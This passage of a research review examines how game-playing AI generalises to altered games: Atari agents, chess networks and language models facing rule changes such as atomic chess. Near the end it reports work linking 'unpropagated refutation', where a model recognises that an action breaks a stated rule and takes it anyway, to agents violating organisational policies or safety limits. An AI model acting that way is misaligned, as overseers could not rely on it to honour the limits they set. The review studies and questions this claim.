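An agent might play "open-loop", going through a memorised sequence of moves without reacting to the screen. Any change to the game's timing would then ruin its play. The study's setup makes it unlikely that an agent played purely this way. Each episode started after a random number of idle steps, and at every step there was a 25% chance that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. This randomness would soon put a fixed sequence out of sync with the game.

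Agents could have learned routines that depend on objects being in exactly their usual places. In Space Invaders, moving the shields that the player hides behind three pixels to the right, a change people often don't notice, cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475 and MDQN's from 6,183 to 820. In Freeway, MDQN scored almost nothing with the cars stopped in one arrangement and 40 with them stopped in another. IMPALA did better in the first arrangement, scoring 35 there and 11 in the second. Someone who tested only one arrangement could have concluded that MDQN copes with stationary cars or that it doesn't, depending on the arrangement.

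Some alterations change how many points are available. Removing enemies also removes the points for defeating them. In Kangaroo, agents tend to fight monkeys instead of rescuing the baby, so a score of 0 without monkeys partly reflects the loss of their main source of points. Subtracting the score of random play doesn't correct for this, because random play scores about 0 in both versions. Other alterations make more points available. In Asterix, changing the main character raised people's scores from 1,358 to 20,384, but it also raised the score of random play from 219 to 2,063.

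One way to check whether agents can still earn points in an altered game is to train new ones on it. Delfosse and colleagues' *HackAtari* paper does this for nine variants. In seven of them, PPO agents trained on the variant did better than those trained on the original, often by a lot. On a new Ms. Pac-Man maze, for instance, agents trained on the original game scored 456 and agents trained on the new maze scored 2,228, so the original agents were missing points that were available.

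The exceptions were Kangaroo without dangers and Donkey Kong without barrels, where PPO scored 0 even after training on the variant. People averaged 12,200 and 50,000 points in these games, so it was possible to score. Zeros from the original agents therefore show that they hadn't learned the route to the goal, but not that they had learned a misleading cue instead, since they may never have earned points for reaching the goal in training.

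These checks support a weaker claim than the paper's. The agents' skills are much narrower than their scores in the original games suggest, and difficulty alone can't explain why. But taking a shortcut means relying on a specific correlate, and the evidence for that is strong only in Pong. In that game, researchers identified the cue, broke its link with the ball, and then repaired an agent by removing the cue. Nobody has shown in the same way what the Space Invaders agents were using the shields for.

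In JAXtari, a partial replication, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 of their rebuilt games and tested it on the altered versions without retraining. Performance fell on most of them, including those that simplified the game or only replaced its images. But they warn that some modifications aren't meaningful tests because they change the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play. For example, one variant of Asteroids penalizes shooting, and an agent can't discover this penalty without further training.

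### Do agents that learn a model hold up better?

An agent that learned how the game works and planned its moves accordingly should depend less on familiar situations. Some evidence for this comes from agents whose models of the game are computer programs.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model watch less than a minute of play and write hundreds of small programs, each describing one regularity. One program might state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player two pixels to the left. The system combines their predictions by multiplication:

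p(next observation) ∝ ∏<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(next observation)<sup>θ<sub>i</sub></sup>.

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the prediction of program *i*, and θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight that grows when the program's predictions match what happened. The method drops programs with very low weights. Because each program covers only one regularity, it should still apply when the same objects appear in a new arrangement. A planner then uses the combined model to choose actions.

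The two altered games rearranged familiar objects. The system scored −13.7 in a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, compared with −12.3 in normal Pong. It collected the first key in both the original Montezuma's Revenge and a version with a new map and more enemies, scoring 100 points each time. PPO never scored in either version, even after 20 million steps.

This loss is much smaller than most of the screen-based agents suffered in HackAtari, even though the variants are probably harder than the originals. But −12.3 is a poor score, so it had less room to fall. The system also received a list of objects instead of pixels and had up to 3,000 steps of practice before each evaluation, so the test wasn't strictly zero-shot. With only two games, it is hard to tell how much of the stability comes from the programs and how much from the object list.

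A model can also learn the correlation it was supposed to avoid. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) built COMET, a tool that searches a game's memory for equations describing how each object moves. From about 8,000 steps of Pong, COMET correctly found the ball's speed, but it also produced an equation in which that speed sets the speed of the opponent's paddle. The two speeds nearly always match, and this equation is simpler than the true rule, which is that the paddle moves down if the ball is lower and up if it is higher. Dillies and colleagues point out that changing the ball's speed and watching the paddle would expose the mistake, or that a language model could choose the more sensible equation. They haven't yet tested whether agents using COMET's models play altered games better.

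Most model-learning agents for Atari use neural networks instead of programs. They learn to predict what the game will do next and then practise on their own predictions. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes an experiment that froze the models of five such agents and tested them separately. The agents were good at Pong, but their models were weak, and a wider test found the same gap across a standard set of 26 Atari games. There seem to be no published results for such agents on altered Atari games without retraining. If their models are unreliable even in the game they trained on, there is little reason to expect the agents to cope with a frozen opponent better than PPO does.

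## Do chess networks keep to the rules in positions and variants they never saw?

An Atari score combines everything an agent does well or badly. In chess, researchers can measure legality (whether a move is allowed) separately from strategy (whether it is good), and a network may get worse at one but not the other. They can also leave the way pieces move unchanged and set up positions that ordinary games never reach, so a new rule can't be the reason if the network then plays illegal moves.

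In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy the moves of the chess engine Stockfish. The data came from *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), which used Stockfish to label positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. The network reads a line of text describing the board and whose turn it is, then gives a probability for each of 1,968 possible moves, and it can choose an illegal one.

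Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed positions that can arise only through promotion, the rule that turns a pawn into another piece (usually a queen) when it reaches the far end of the board. In these positions, a player has more pieces of one kind than at the start, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions made up less than half a percent of the data. The researchers then tested the network on the removed positions, on shuffled starting positions, and on artificial boards where White has two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone king.

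| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches the engine's top choice | Is in the engine's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
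| Any shuffled starting position | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The legality results for extra pieces are good evidence that the network learned how each kind of piece moves, because it can't have memorised these boards. It also mostly followed the rule on pins, where a piece may not move because that would expose its own king to attack. There was a pinned piece in 342 of the puzzles of the removed kinds, and the network's only illegal moves in that set were moves of a pinned piece, in four puzzles.

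The legality figure for Chess960 starting positions is much weaker evidence. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row but leaves the pawns in front of them, so every pawn can still advance one or two squares. A network that always played the same pawn move would score 100%. In 851 of the 959 positions, the network chose a simple pawn advance. The other 108 answers were 74 legal knight moves and 34 illegal moves, so only about 69% of its answers were legal when legality depended on where the shuffled pieces were.

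### Measuring strategy by agreement with an engine

Chance agreement with an engine is higher when there are fewer reasonable moves. At the start of a game, a player has at most 20 legal moves. Mészáros and colleagues point out that the network and Stockfish both rarely advance a pawn by only one square, which leaves about 12. A random choice among those 12 would be in Stockfish's top ten about 83% of the time, so the network's 88.8% is not very impressive. Its 22.7% agreement with Stockfish's top choice is also only modestly better than the 15.6% it would have got by always moving the d-pawn two squares. The network moved either the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 72% of the positions, while Stockfish did so in 28%. The network's openings apparently depend much less on the arrangement of the back row than they should.

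On the crowded boards, low agreement with Stockfish may make the network's moves look worse than they are. With nine knights and three rooks, White has very roughly 70 legal moves, so a random legal move would match Stockfish's top choice about 1% of the time and be in its top ten about 14% of the time. The network did no better. But White is winning overwhelmingly, and many moves may force checkmate. Stockfish ranks the quickest mate first, whereas Ruoss and colleagues gave every forced mate the same value when they labelled the training data and broke ties arbitrarily. Training therefore did little to teach the network to choose the quickest mate. Checking whether the network goes on to win would be more informative.

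Extra queens cause a similar problem, because they often give one side several winning moves. The puzzles are a fairer test because they usually have only one good move. On puzzles with the removed kinds of position, the network's agreement with the engine fell only from 70.5% to 67.7%, and the share it solved from beginning to end fell from 58.8% to 54.7%. The network still played legally and kept its strategy under this fairly mild change.

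Large language models, which learn chess from general text, are less reliable. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested them on common openings, positions reached by random moves, and boards with pieces scattered at random. The models proposed illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar, even though the rules stayed the same. Without extended reasoning, their move quality on the scattered boards was no better than random play, partly because an illegal move was scored as equivalent to being checkmated and the random player chose only legal moves. Extra reasoning improved performance. The models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the strongest.

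### Chess960 and Horde

Chess960 gets its name from its 960 possible starting positions. The two sides' back rows mirror each other, the king starts between its rooks, and each player's bishops start on opposite colours. The goal and the way each piece moves are the same as in standard chess. Castling, in which the king and a rook move in a single turn, needs some adjustment because the two pieces may start on unusual squares.

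In Horde, Black has the normal pieces, but White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmating Black. Since White has no king to checkmate, Black wins by capturing all of White's pawns and any pieces they have promoted to.

Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in a six-player tournament for each game. The other players were Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels, which weaken it by adding noise to its search. For Horde they used Fairy-Stockfish, a version that supports many variants. They also let people and bots play the network on Lichess.

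| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Average rating of Lichess opponents | 1572 | 2041 | 1650 |
| Lichess games against people | 14% | 57% | 76% |

The small differences in legality add up over a game. If errors were independent, the network would make 40 legal moves in a row in about 97% of standard games, 77% of Chess960 games and 19% of Horde games.

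In the tournaments, the network's rating relative to the same engines was about 230 points lower at Chess960 than at standard chess. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game, so the network's trouble was with the positions that came later.

But on Lichess the network's ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost equal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that this is because people also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, which Chess960 takes away. Stockfish searches for a move in whatever position it faces, so shuffling the pieces weakens it much less. If the network and its human opponents weaken by about the same amount, the network's rating can stay the same.

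This explanation is plausible, but the Lichess games can't confirm it because the opponents were so different. The network mostly played bots in standard chess and people in Chess960, where its opponents' average rating was much higher. Its Chess960 rating is also hard to reconcile with its results. It won 23% of those games and drew 14%. By the Elo formula, that 30% score against players rated 2041 should correspond to a rating of about 1890, not 1571. One possible reason is that the opponents varied greatly in strength, since a loss to a far stronger player hardly changes a rating.

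A network's rating can depend heavily on its pool of opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people but 2299 against bots, in the same game. They give three possible reasons: people resign lost positions, people and bots rarely play each other so their ratings may not be comparable, and bots may punish tactical mistakes more severely. When a smaller network of theirs played only bots, its rating was 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), which studies concepts inside the larger network, also describes a drop towards amateur level in Chess960. The tournament and the bot games are therefore better evidence than the nearly equal ratings, and they show that changing only the starting position can greatly reduce a network's strength.

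### Did the network adapt to Horde's goal?

Mészáros and colleagues write that when the network plays Black in Horde, it learns that capturing pieces is advantageous, and that it plays better with this new goal than as White, with 36 pawns and the usual goal. They treat this as a basic form of adaptation. But the network wasn't trained on Horde, and its input doesn't indicate which game it is playing or how Black wins. It only predicts the move Stockfish would make in standard chess.

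Capturing is usually a good idea in standard chess too, so a network that captures white pawns in Horde may be pursuing Black's goal of removing them all or just following an old habit. In atomic chess, that habit can be disastrous because captures also destroy nearby pieces. A test in Horde needs similar positions, where the natural capture is a mistake under Black's new goal.

The results for the two colours also don't support the claim. Mészáros and colleagues report 31 wins in 250 games as White and 76 in 250 as Black, but their table of individual match-ups gives only 45 wins as Black, and 76 is the total for both colours. The network still did somewhat better as Black, but so did the other players. Black won 61% of the 1,000 games that the engines played against each other.

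A comparison with the weakest engine is more revealing. Against the other four engines, each of these two players had 200 games with each colour:

| Player | Wins as White | Wins as Black |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 10% | 12% |
| Weakest Fairy-Stockfish | 5.5% | 27% |

An engine that knows the goal did much better as Black than as White, whereas the network did hardly any better. The network was relatively strong as White, with the strange army and the familiar goal, and relatively weak as Black, with the familiar army and the new goal. This suggests that it failed to adapt to the new goal, although the different positions that White and Black face may also be part of the reason.

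### What if training never shows a rule?

Training data without promotions still contains millions of examples of how queens and bishops move. A harder test is to remove all examples of a rule. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes networks trained on games in which neither king is ever in check (under attack), which made up 9.1% of the games in the original data. A player in check must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack, and these games contain no examples of this.

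Players can't block a check from a knight, because knights jump over other pieces. Even so, a short period of further training on replies to knight checks raised the share of probability on legal replies from 44% to 58% in 860 positions where blocking was possible. The network could apply part of what it learned about one kind of check to another, but it still put a lot of probability on illegal moves. A network that keeps to the rules with a third queen on the board therefore won't necessarily do so when the relevant rule was missing from training.

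### Can a network keep track of the board?

The network that copies Stockfish is given the board before every move, so it doesn't have to keep track of the pieces. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) tested whether networks can work out the position from a list of moves. They trained four types of network on 10 million Lichess games to give the full position after each move. They counted an answer as correct only if it got all 64 squares and 11 other details right, such as castling rights and move counters.

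Walker and Lyons tested the networks on new games between people and on games where both sides chose legal moves at random. The random games lasted much longer, so they also made a set of random games cut to the same lengths as the human ones. The ranges below cover the largest network of each type, with about 35 to 43 million parameters. A half-move is one move by one player.

| Test games | Average half-moves | Positions entirely correct | Games without any error |
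|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 69 | 99.95–99.99% | 99.0–99.8% |
| Random games, cut to human lengths | 69 | 96.6–99.0% | 73.6–89.4% |
| Full random games | 328 | 61.2–81.1% | 4.4–10.8% |

The networks looked almost perfect on human games, with accuracy above 99.9% even when Walker and Lyons excluded positions that appeared in the training data. But accuracy dropped on random games, so some of what the networks had learned evidently worked only for the sorts of positions people reach. Unfamiliar moves can't explain the drop, because every move in the random games also appears somewhere in the training data. A difference in the amount of training data can't explain it either, because all three tests used the same trained networks.

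A transformer with about 8 million parameters was completely right on 74% of positions in human games but on 39% in the shortened random games. The gap was smaller for larger networks.

For the largest networks, most of the decline came in the longer games, and part of it came from errors in the move counters rather than the board. One type of network got the whole board right in 87% of positions but both move counters right in only 66%. A wrong counter makes the whole answer wrong, even though it usually doesn't affect which moves are legal. That network's 61% score for fully correct answers therefore understates how well it tracked the board.

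This experiment tests how a network represents the current state and gives little evidence about how it chooses moves. The researchers trained these networks directly on the correct positions, so a network trained only to predict moves might not represent the board as accurately, or might not use that representation.

### Searching for illegal moves

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) studied networks that choose each move based on the earlier moves in the game. The paper calls a network *sound* if it chooses a legal move after every possible legal sequence. Testing every sequence is impossible, but one illegal move proves that a network isn't sound.

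They trained 24 networks on different sets of games and in different ways, then had each one play Black against an opponent designed to make it fail. On every turn, the opponent did the following:

1. It considered each of its own legal moves.
2. For each one, it found the illegal reply to which the network gave the highest probability.
3. It played the move for which that probability was greatest.

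None of the 24 networks was sound. Those trained on the largest datasets made legal moves 99.75% to 99.98% of the time in ordinary tests, but the opponent got a network trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move in 97% of attempts.

A network trained on 16 million Lichess games did better, failing just under 39% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was good at steering play back towards familiar positions. To test this, they began with 60 random legal half-moves instead of ten moves from a game in its training data, and the failure rate rose to 86%. Against an opponent that moved at random, the failure rate rose from 11% to 50%, so the problem isn't limited to opponents that choose moves to cause errors.

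The random-game and Lichess networks differ in both the kind and the amount of training data, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. Among networks trained on random games, more data reduced errors but still left many. A random opponent caused an illegal move in 95% of attempts with 500,000 training games, 85% with 2 million and 67% with 10 million.

Soundness is a demanding standard because the network has to play without seeing the board, and a single mistake counts as failure. The tests can also run longer than any game in training, and many of the networks suddenly became unreliable past that length. This is a limitation, since the length of a game doesn't change how the pieces move, but it is different from misunderstanding an ordinary position.

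Balogh and Jelasity also used a probe to test whether illegal moves came from a mistaken picture of the board. They tried attacks that chose moves to make the probe's reading as inaccurate as possible. When these attacks led the Lichess network to make an illegal move, that move was legal on the board as the probe read it only 19% of the time. They concluded that the board readings have little causal connection with the network's choices. However, they probed only the network's last layer, so a representation of the board in an earlier layer may still have influenced the move.

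### Puzzle positions and game positions

In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained three versions of KinGPT, a small network with 25 million parameters, to give the best move in a position. One learned from puzzles, one from games between versions of Stockfish, and one from both. Tang then tested them on 300 new puzzles in which the player can force checkmate within three moves.

| Training positions | Number of positions | Characters processed in training | Correct moves | Legal moves |
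|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 13,341,057 | 500 billion | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| Engine games | 54,681 | 25 billion | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| Both | 13,395,738 | 500 billion | 84.6% | 99.5% |

Tang argues that the kind of position a network trains on is a dominant factor in whether it makes legal moves, and that high puzzle scores come largely from matching patterns. The puzzle-trained version shows that a small network can score well on puzzles without any experience of full games. Its test puzzles were new but of a familiar kind, so its success is weak evidence of how it would play elsewhere. Tang describes KinGPT as unable to generalise beyond puzzles but tested it only on puzzles.

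The network trained on puzzles had 244 times as many positions and 20 times as much training as the one trained on games, so the contrast between 81.7% and 2.2% doesn't show that puzzles teach chess better than games do. The game network also went over each of its positions about 12 times as often, which would have made it easier to memorise them without learning general rules. Only 28.3% of its moves were legal, which suggests that it hadn't learned how the pieces move. To separate the kind of data from the amount, Tang could train one network on 54,681 puzzle positions and another on 13 million game positions.

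Mészáros and colleagues trained their network on about 525 million positions from ordinary games. In ordinary puzzles, it always made a legal move and matched the engine's choice 70.5% of the time. This score isn't directly comparable with KinGPT's, because the network is more than ten times as large and its puzzles weren't limited to checkmates. But it shows that a network can learn to solve puzzles from game positions, and the game-trained KinGPT probably failed mainly because it had too few positions to learn from.

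## Can language models apply a stated rule that conflicts with the game they know?

Chess networks that copy Stockfish cannot read a new rule, but a researcher can describe one to a language model in plain English. If the model then plays badly, it may have misunderstood the rule or failed to work out its consequences. It may also have worked them out correctly but still played as it would in the old game.

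Wu and colleagues made an early attempt to tell these apart in 2023. They gave four language models 11 tasks, each in its usual form and with one assumption changed, such as addition in base 9 instead of base 10. In the chess task, the model read a four-move opening and had to decide whether it was legal. In the altered version, the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, so White could begin by moving a knight to g3 but not to f3, which no knight could reach in one move.

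Half of the 400 openings were legal only with the usual arrangement and half only with the swapped one, so guessing would score about 50%. As a comprehension check, the researchers also asked each model where the knights and bishops started. These are the results when they told the models to think step by step:

| Model | Usual arrangement | Knights and bishops swapped | Comprehension check, swapped |
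|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.2% | 48.9% | 93.3% |
| Claude 1.3 | 60.2% | 50.4% | 100% |
| PaLM-2 | 48.5% | 51.2% | 23.3% |

PaLM-2 couldn't do the usual task, so its score on the altered one doesn't show whether it can apply a changed rule. GPT-4's results are more informative. Under the altered rule, it always gave the pieces' correct starting positions, but it did little better than guessing when it had to follow them for four moves.

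GPT-4 didn't simply ignore the change, though. Every opening has opposite answers under the two arrangements, so GPT-4 would have scored only about 12% if it had kept using the old arrangement. Its 54% could mean that it used the new starting squares for about half of the openings and the old ones for the rest, or that it guessed.

The card game SET gave a similar result. Each card has a colour, a shape, a shading and a number, and three cards form a valid set if each of these features is the same on all three or different on all three. Given two cards of a set, GPT-4 always found the third. Wu and colleagues then changed the rule for numbers, so that exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number. Under this rule, GPT-4 found the right card only 21% of the time, or 61% when it reasoned step by step.

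Worked examples helped too. In base 9, GPT-4's accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from 39% with no examples to 88% with 16. These gains support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning and reciting can coexist. GPT-4 could do much of the altered task, but not reliably when given only the rule.

These four models are long out of date. The most direct evidence on newer models comes from a chess variant in which one new rule turns many good moves into blunders.

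### Atomic chess

In atomic chess, every capture causes an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece, and any pieces other than pawns on the eight surrounding squares. A player whose king explodes loses immediately, and players may not make a capture that would blow up their own king. The board, pieces and notation are the same as in standard chess.

Here is a made-up position with White to move:

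- White has a king on g1, a queen on h5, a rook on e4 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2.
- Black has a king on g8, a rook on f8, a knight on d5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

In standard chess, White should take the knight with the queen, because nothing defends it. Taking the pawn on h7 would lose the queen to Black's king.

Under atomic rules, taking the knight also destroys White's queen and the white rook diagonally next to the knight. White is left with a king and three pawns, while Black still has a rook. But taking the pawn on h7 now wins immediately, because Black's king is next to that square.

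In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti collected 200 Lichess positions in which the best standard move is a severe blunder under atomic rules. Of these, 100 came from standard games and 100 from atomic games. They gave each position to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two models from early 2026, once under standard rules and once under atomic rules.

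A move's score is how much it lowers the player's chance of winning compared with the best move, as estimated by an engine. In the position above, taking the knight loses nothing under standard rules and nearly 100 percentage points under atomic rules.

On average, the models lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much winning chance under atomic rules as under standard rules on the same boards. More reasoning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models did far worse when the researchers didn't state the rule. Comparing the two games on positions the researchers hadn't filtered for conflict hid the effect.

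The pair describe these results in several papers, all with the same range of ratios, so the papers shouldn't count as separate confirmations. The ratios also don't show how well the models played. If a model loses 4 points on average in standard chess, a ratio of 2.1 means it loses about 8 in atomic chess, which may be respectable. If it loses 15 in standard chess, a ratio of 4.6 means it loses 69.

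### Is the old game to blame?

Co and Konuganti call the problem "policy-level memorization", meaning that the models have stored habits of choosing moves rather than text that a researcher could get them to repeat. The results fit this explanation well, but they also fit some less interesting ones.

Atomic chess may just be harder than ordinary chess, because the player also has to check up to eight more squares after every possible capture. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem in one of their music tasks, which required models to recall notes from a famous tune in an unusual key. A musician might recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, so the altered task would contain the original task plus another step.

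The comparison with unfiltered positions is the best evidence against the explanation that atomic chess is just harder in general. If it were, the models should have done clearly worse at it on those positions too. But choosing positions where a natural move is a severe blunder also means choosing positions where mistakes do a lot of damage, so even a player with no chess habits might lose more of their chance of winning on them under atomic rules.

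The 100 positions from standard games could be especially sharp. People playing standard chess don't guard against explosions, so these positions may often contain an immediate atomic win, as the made-up position does. Almost any other move would then be worse. If the gap is much larger on these positions than on the 100 from atomic games, sharpness is probably part of the reason.

A weakened version of Fairy-Stockfish would be a useful control, because it plays both games and what it does in one doesn't affect how it plays the other. If it also lost two to four times as much under atomic rules on these 200 boards, the ratio would be weak evidence of memorisation.

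The most direct check is to see which bad moves the models choose. Suppose ten moves in a position are blunders in atomic chess, and one of them is the best move in standard chess. A model that is still playing standard chess should choose that move most of the time, while one that only has trouble working out the explosions should choose it about as often as each of the other blunders, or somewhat more often if it looks natural for other reasons.

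Removing the rule was bound to hurt performance somewhat, so the drop is less informative than it seems. The researchers had selected positions where the best standard move is a blunder under the explosion rule, and a model with no reason to expect explosions should play that move. The result does show that the models use the rule when they have it, so Co and Konuganti conclude in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* that the models can partly use such rules.

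The abstracts mention no human players, so it is unclear how much worse people would do under the changed rules. Someone who has played chess for years would probably also take the knight on d5 now and then in a first game of atomic chess. Even a small comparison would help. For Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a test of standard chess, five experienced players each tried 20 puzzles and scored between 40% and 75%. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40% on the full set of 100. Repeating the exercise with atomic positions and chess players new to the variant would take a few hours.

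### Moves that a model refutes and then plays

The models' written reasoning provides evidence that scores can't. Co and Konuganti read through it and found a recurring pattern that they call "unpropagated refutation". In the position above, it would look like this:

1. The model considers taking the knight on d5, which looks like a free piece.
2. It works out that the explosion would also destroy its own queen and rook, and concludes that the move is bad.
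3. It plays the move anyway.

If this is what happens, the model has understood the rule and applied it correctly to the move, so neither misunderstanding nor the difficulty of working out the explosions explains the mistake. The model judges the move correctly, but that judgment doesn't determine which move it chooses. This is the "habit" hypothesis from earlier, in which an agent represents what matters but its old habits select the move.

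The evidence is still limited because it comes from reading examples, and the abstracts give no figure for how often the pattern occurs. Co and Konuganti call it the dominant failure in combining the parts of the task, but we would also need to know how often the models refute a move and then correctly drop it. If they drop 95 refuted moves for every 5 they play, habit has only a weak influence on them.

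The written reasoning may also be an incomplete record of how the model chose. The model might have rejected the capture, wrongly judged several alternatives to be worse, and returned to it. That would be a mistake in comparing moves, which could happen in any difficult position. Or the model might have lost track of its own conclusion in a long chain of reasoning. A researcher could distinguish these cases by giving the model a short summary of its refutation and asking it to choose again. A model that had lost track of its conclusion should now avoid the move, while one that had misjudged the alternatives should repeat it.

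*Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, by Co and Konuganti, connects this to AI agents that must follow an organisation's policies or safety limits. The models had the atomic rule word for word in their standing instructions and submitted their moves through a software tool, much as such an agent would submit an action. The paper describes the models as recognising that an action breaks the stated rule and then taking it.

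But the benchmark mostly measures strategy, not legality. Taking the knight on d5 is legal in atomic chess, though it is a very bad move. An agent that notices the problem and still chooses poorly has a real weakness, but it hasn't knowingly broken a rule. To test whether agents knowingly break rules, researchers could use positions where the best move in standard chess would blow up the player's own king, which atomic chess prohibits.

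### Unfamiliar boards under familiar rules

Language models may play atomic chess poorly partly because they have seen little of it. Pleiss and colleagues found that models play worse in unfamiliar positions even under the usual rules. Newer models did better, but they improved least when the pieces were placed at random. Extra reasoning also brought a smaller relative gain per word in unfamiliar positions.

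Unfamiliar boards can't explain the atomic gap, however, because Co and Konuganti used identical boards for both games, and a strange board should hurt the model under either set of rules. Training data may still contribute to the gap, because it includes far fewer atomic games and so provides fewer examples of which atomic moves are worth considering.

### Changing only the notation

If models depend heavily on familiar patterns, disguising a game should hurt them even when its structure stays the same. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tried this with tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe on the following grid, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

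| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

A player who holds 2 and 7 threatens to win by taking 6, just as a player with two crosses in the top row threatens to complete it. Because this grid is well known, Rada and Lisý made another version by adding 5 to every number, which raises the winning total to 30. They also turned the original number game into a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in three jumps.

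Each model played 100 games of each version against a perfect opponent. The table shows how often each model chose a best move, excluding positions where every move was equally good.

| Model | Ordinary tic-tac-toe | Numbers adding up to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 97.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% |
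| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.5% |

Rada and Lisý conclude that the disguises, including similar ones for the game Nim, left performance largely unchanged. The average here fell only from about 93% to 92%, but the effect varied by model and by disguise. With this disguise, two models got clearly worse and three did slightly better. The river story hurt a different pair, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen.

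The models often recognised tic-tac-toe when it was disguised. When the markers were only renamed and the name of the game was left out, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mentioned tic-tac-toe in almost all the available summaries of its reasoning. When the game used numbers adding up to 30, it mentioned tic-tac-toe in only 26% of them, but still chose a best move 99% of the time. Recalling tic-tac-toe positions probably can't explain all of that success, although a model may recognise a game without saying so.

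A disguise is a much milder test than atomic chess because a model can undo the disguise. It can translate the numbers into squares, play tic-tac-toe and translate its move back. The models wrote more as the disguises became harder, which would fit with their translating in this way. A model can't translate atomic chess into standard chess, because the same capture has different results in the two games. Wu and colleagues similarly distinguish changes that a model can reverse from changes that require it to work under the new conditions.

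Rada and Lisý also found that leading models can play a familiar game badly even when its rules are unchanged. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games of Connect Four against a program that chooses moves by simulating thousands of random continuations. The models won none of the 30 games and lasted about ten moves on average. They had beaten a random opponent every time, so they could follow the rules. Weak planning is enough to explain such losses, and it would hurt a model in an altered game too.

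### Working out what a rule implies

To apply a new rule, a model first has to work out what each move does. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested this ability separately from choosing a move. The models received a game's rules in a formal logical language, along with the current state and the players' moves, and had to write out the next state.

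| Model | Next state entirely correct, average of 35 games | Next state entirely correct, chess |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15% |

The researchers suspected that a model might use what it knows about chess when it sees the word "rook", instead of reading the rule. They repeated the tasks with all the names replaced by numbered placeholders, unrelated English words or random strings. The three stronger models generally did well in most settings. This makes it more plausible that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could correctly calculate a single explosion in atomic chess.

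Choosing a good move usually takes more than one such step. If errors were independent, a model that gets 95.6% of next states right would get ten in a row right only 64% of the time. Accuracy did fall when Świechowski and colleagues asked for the state several moves later. A model might therefore correctly predict what a capture destroys and still misjudge the position that follows. That would make it worse at atomic chess even if habits from ordinary chess had no influence, but it wouldn't explain why a model plays a move it has just correctly rejected.

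### Rotated and mirrored boards

Disguises seem to matter more when a model has to judge a chess position. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six language models to score positions in hundredths of a pawn, as a chess engine does. The models then scored the same positions with the board rotated or mirrored. For rotations, the researchers used endgames without pawns, since pawns move in only one direction. Giving such a position a quarter turn puts every piece on a different square but doesn't change who is winning.

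GPT-5.1's average error was about 362 on standard positions and more than 2,500 on the rotation test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Turbo were much more consistent. Song and colleagues infer that GPT-5.1 relies on matching familiar patterns.

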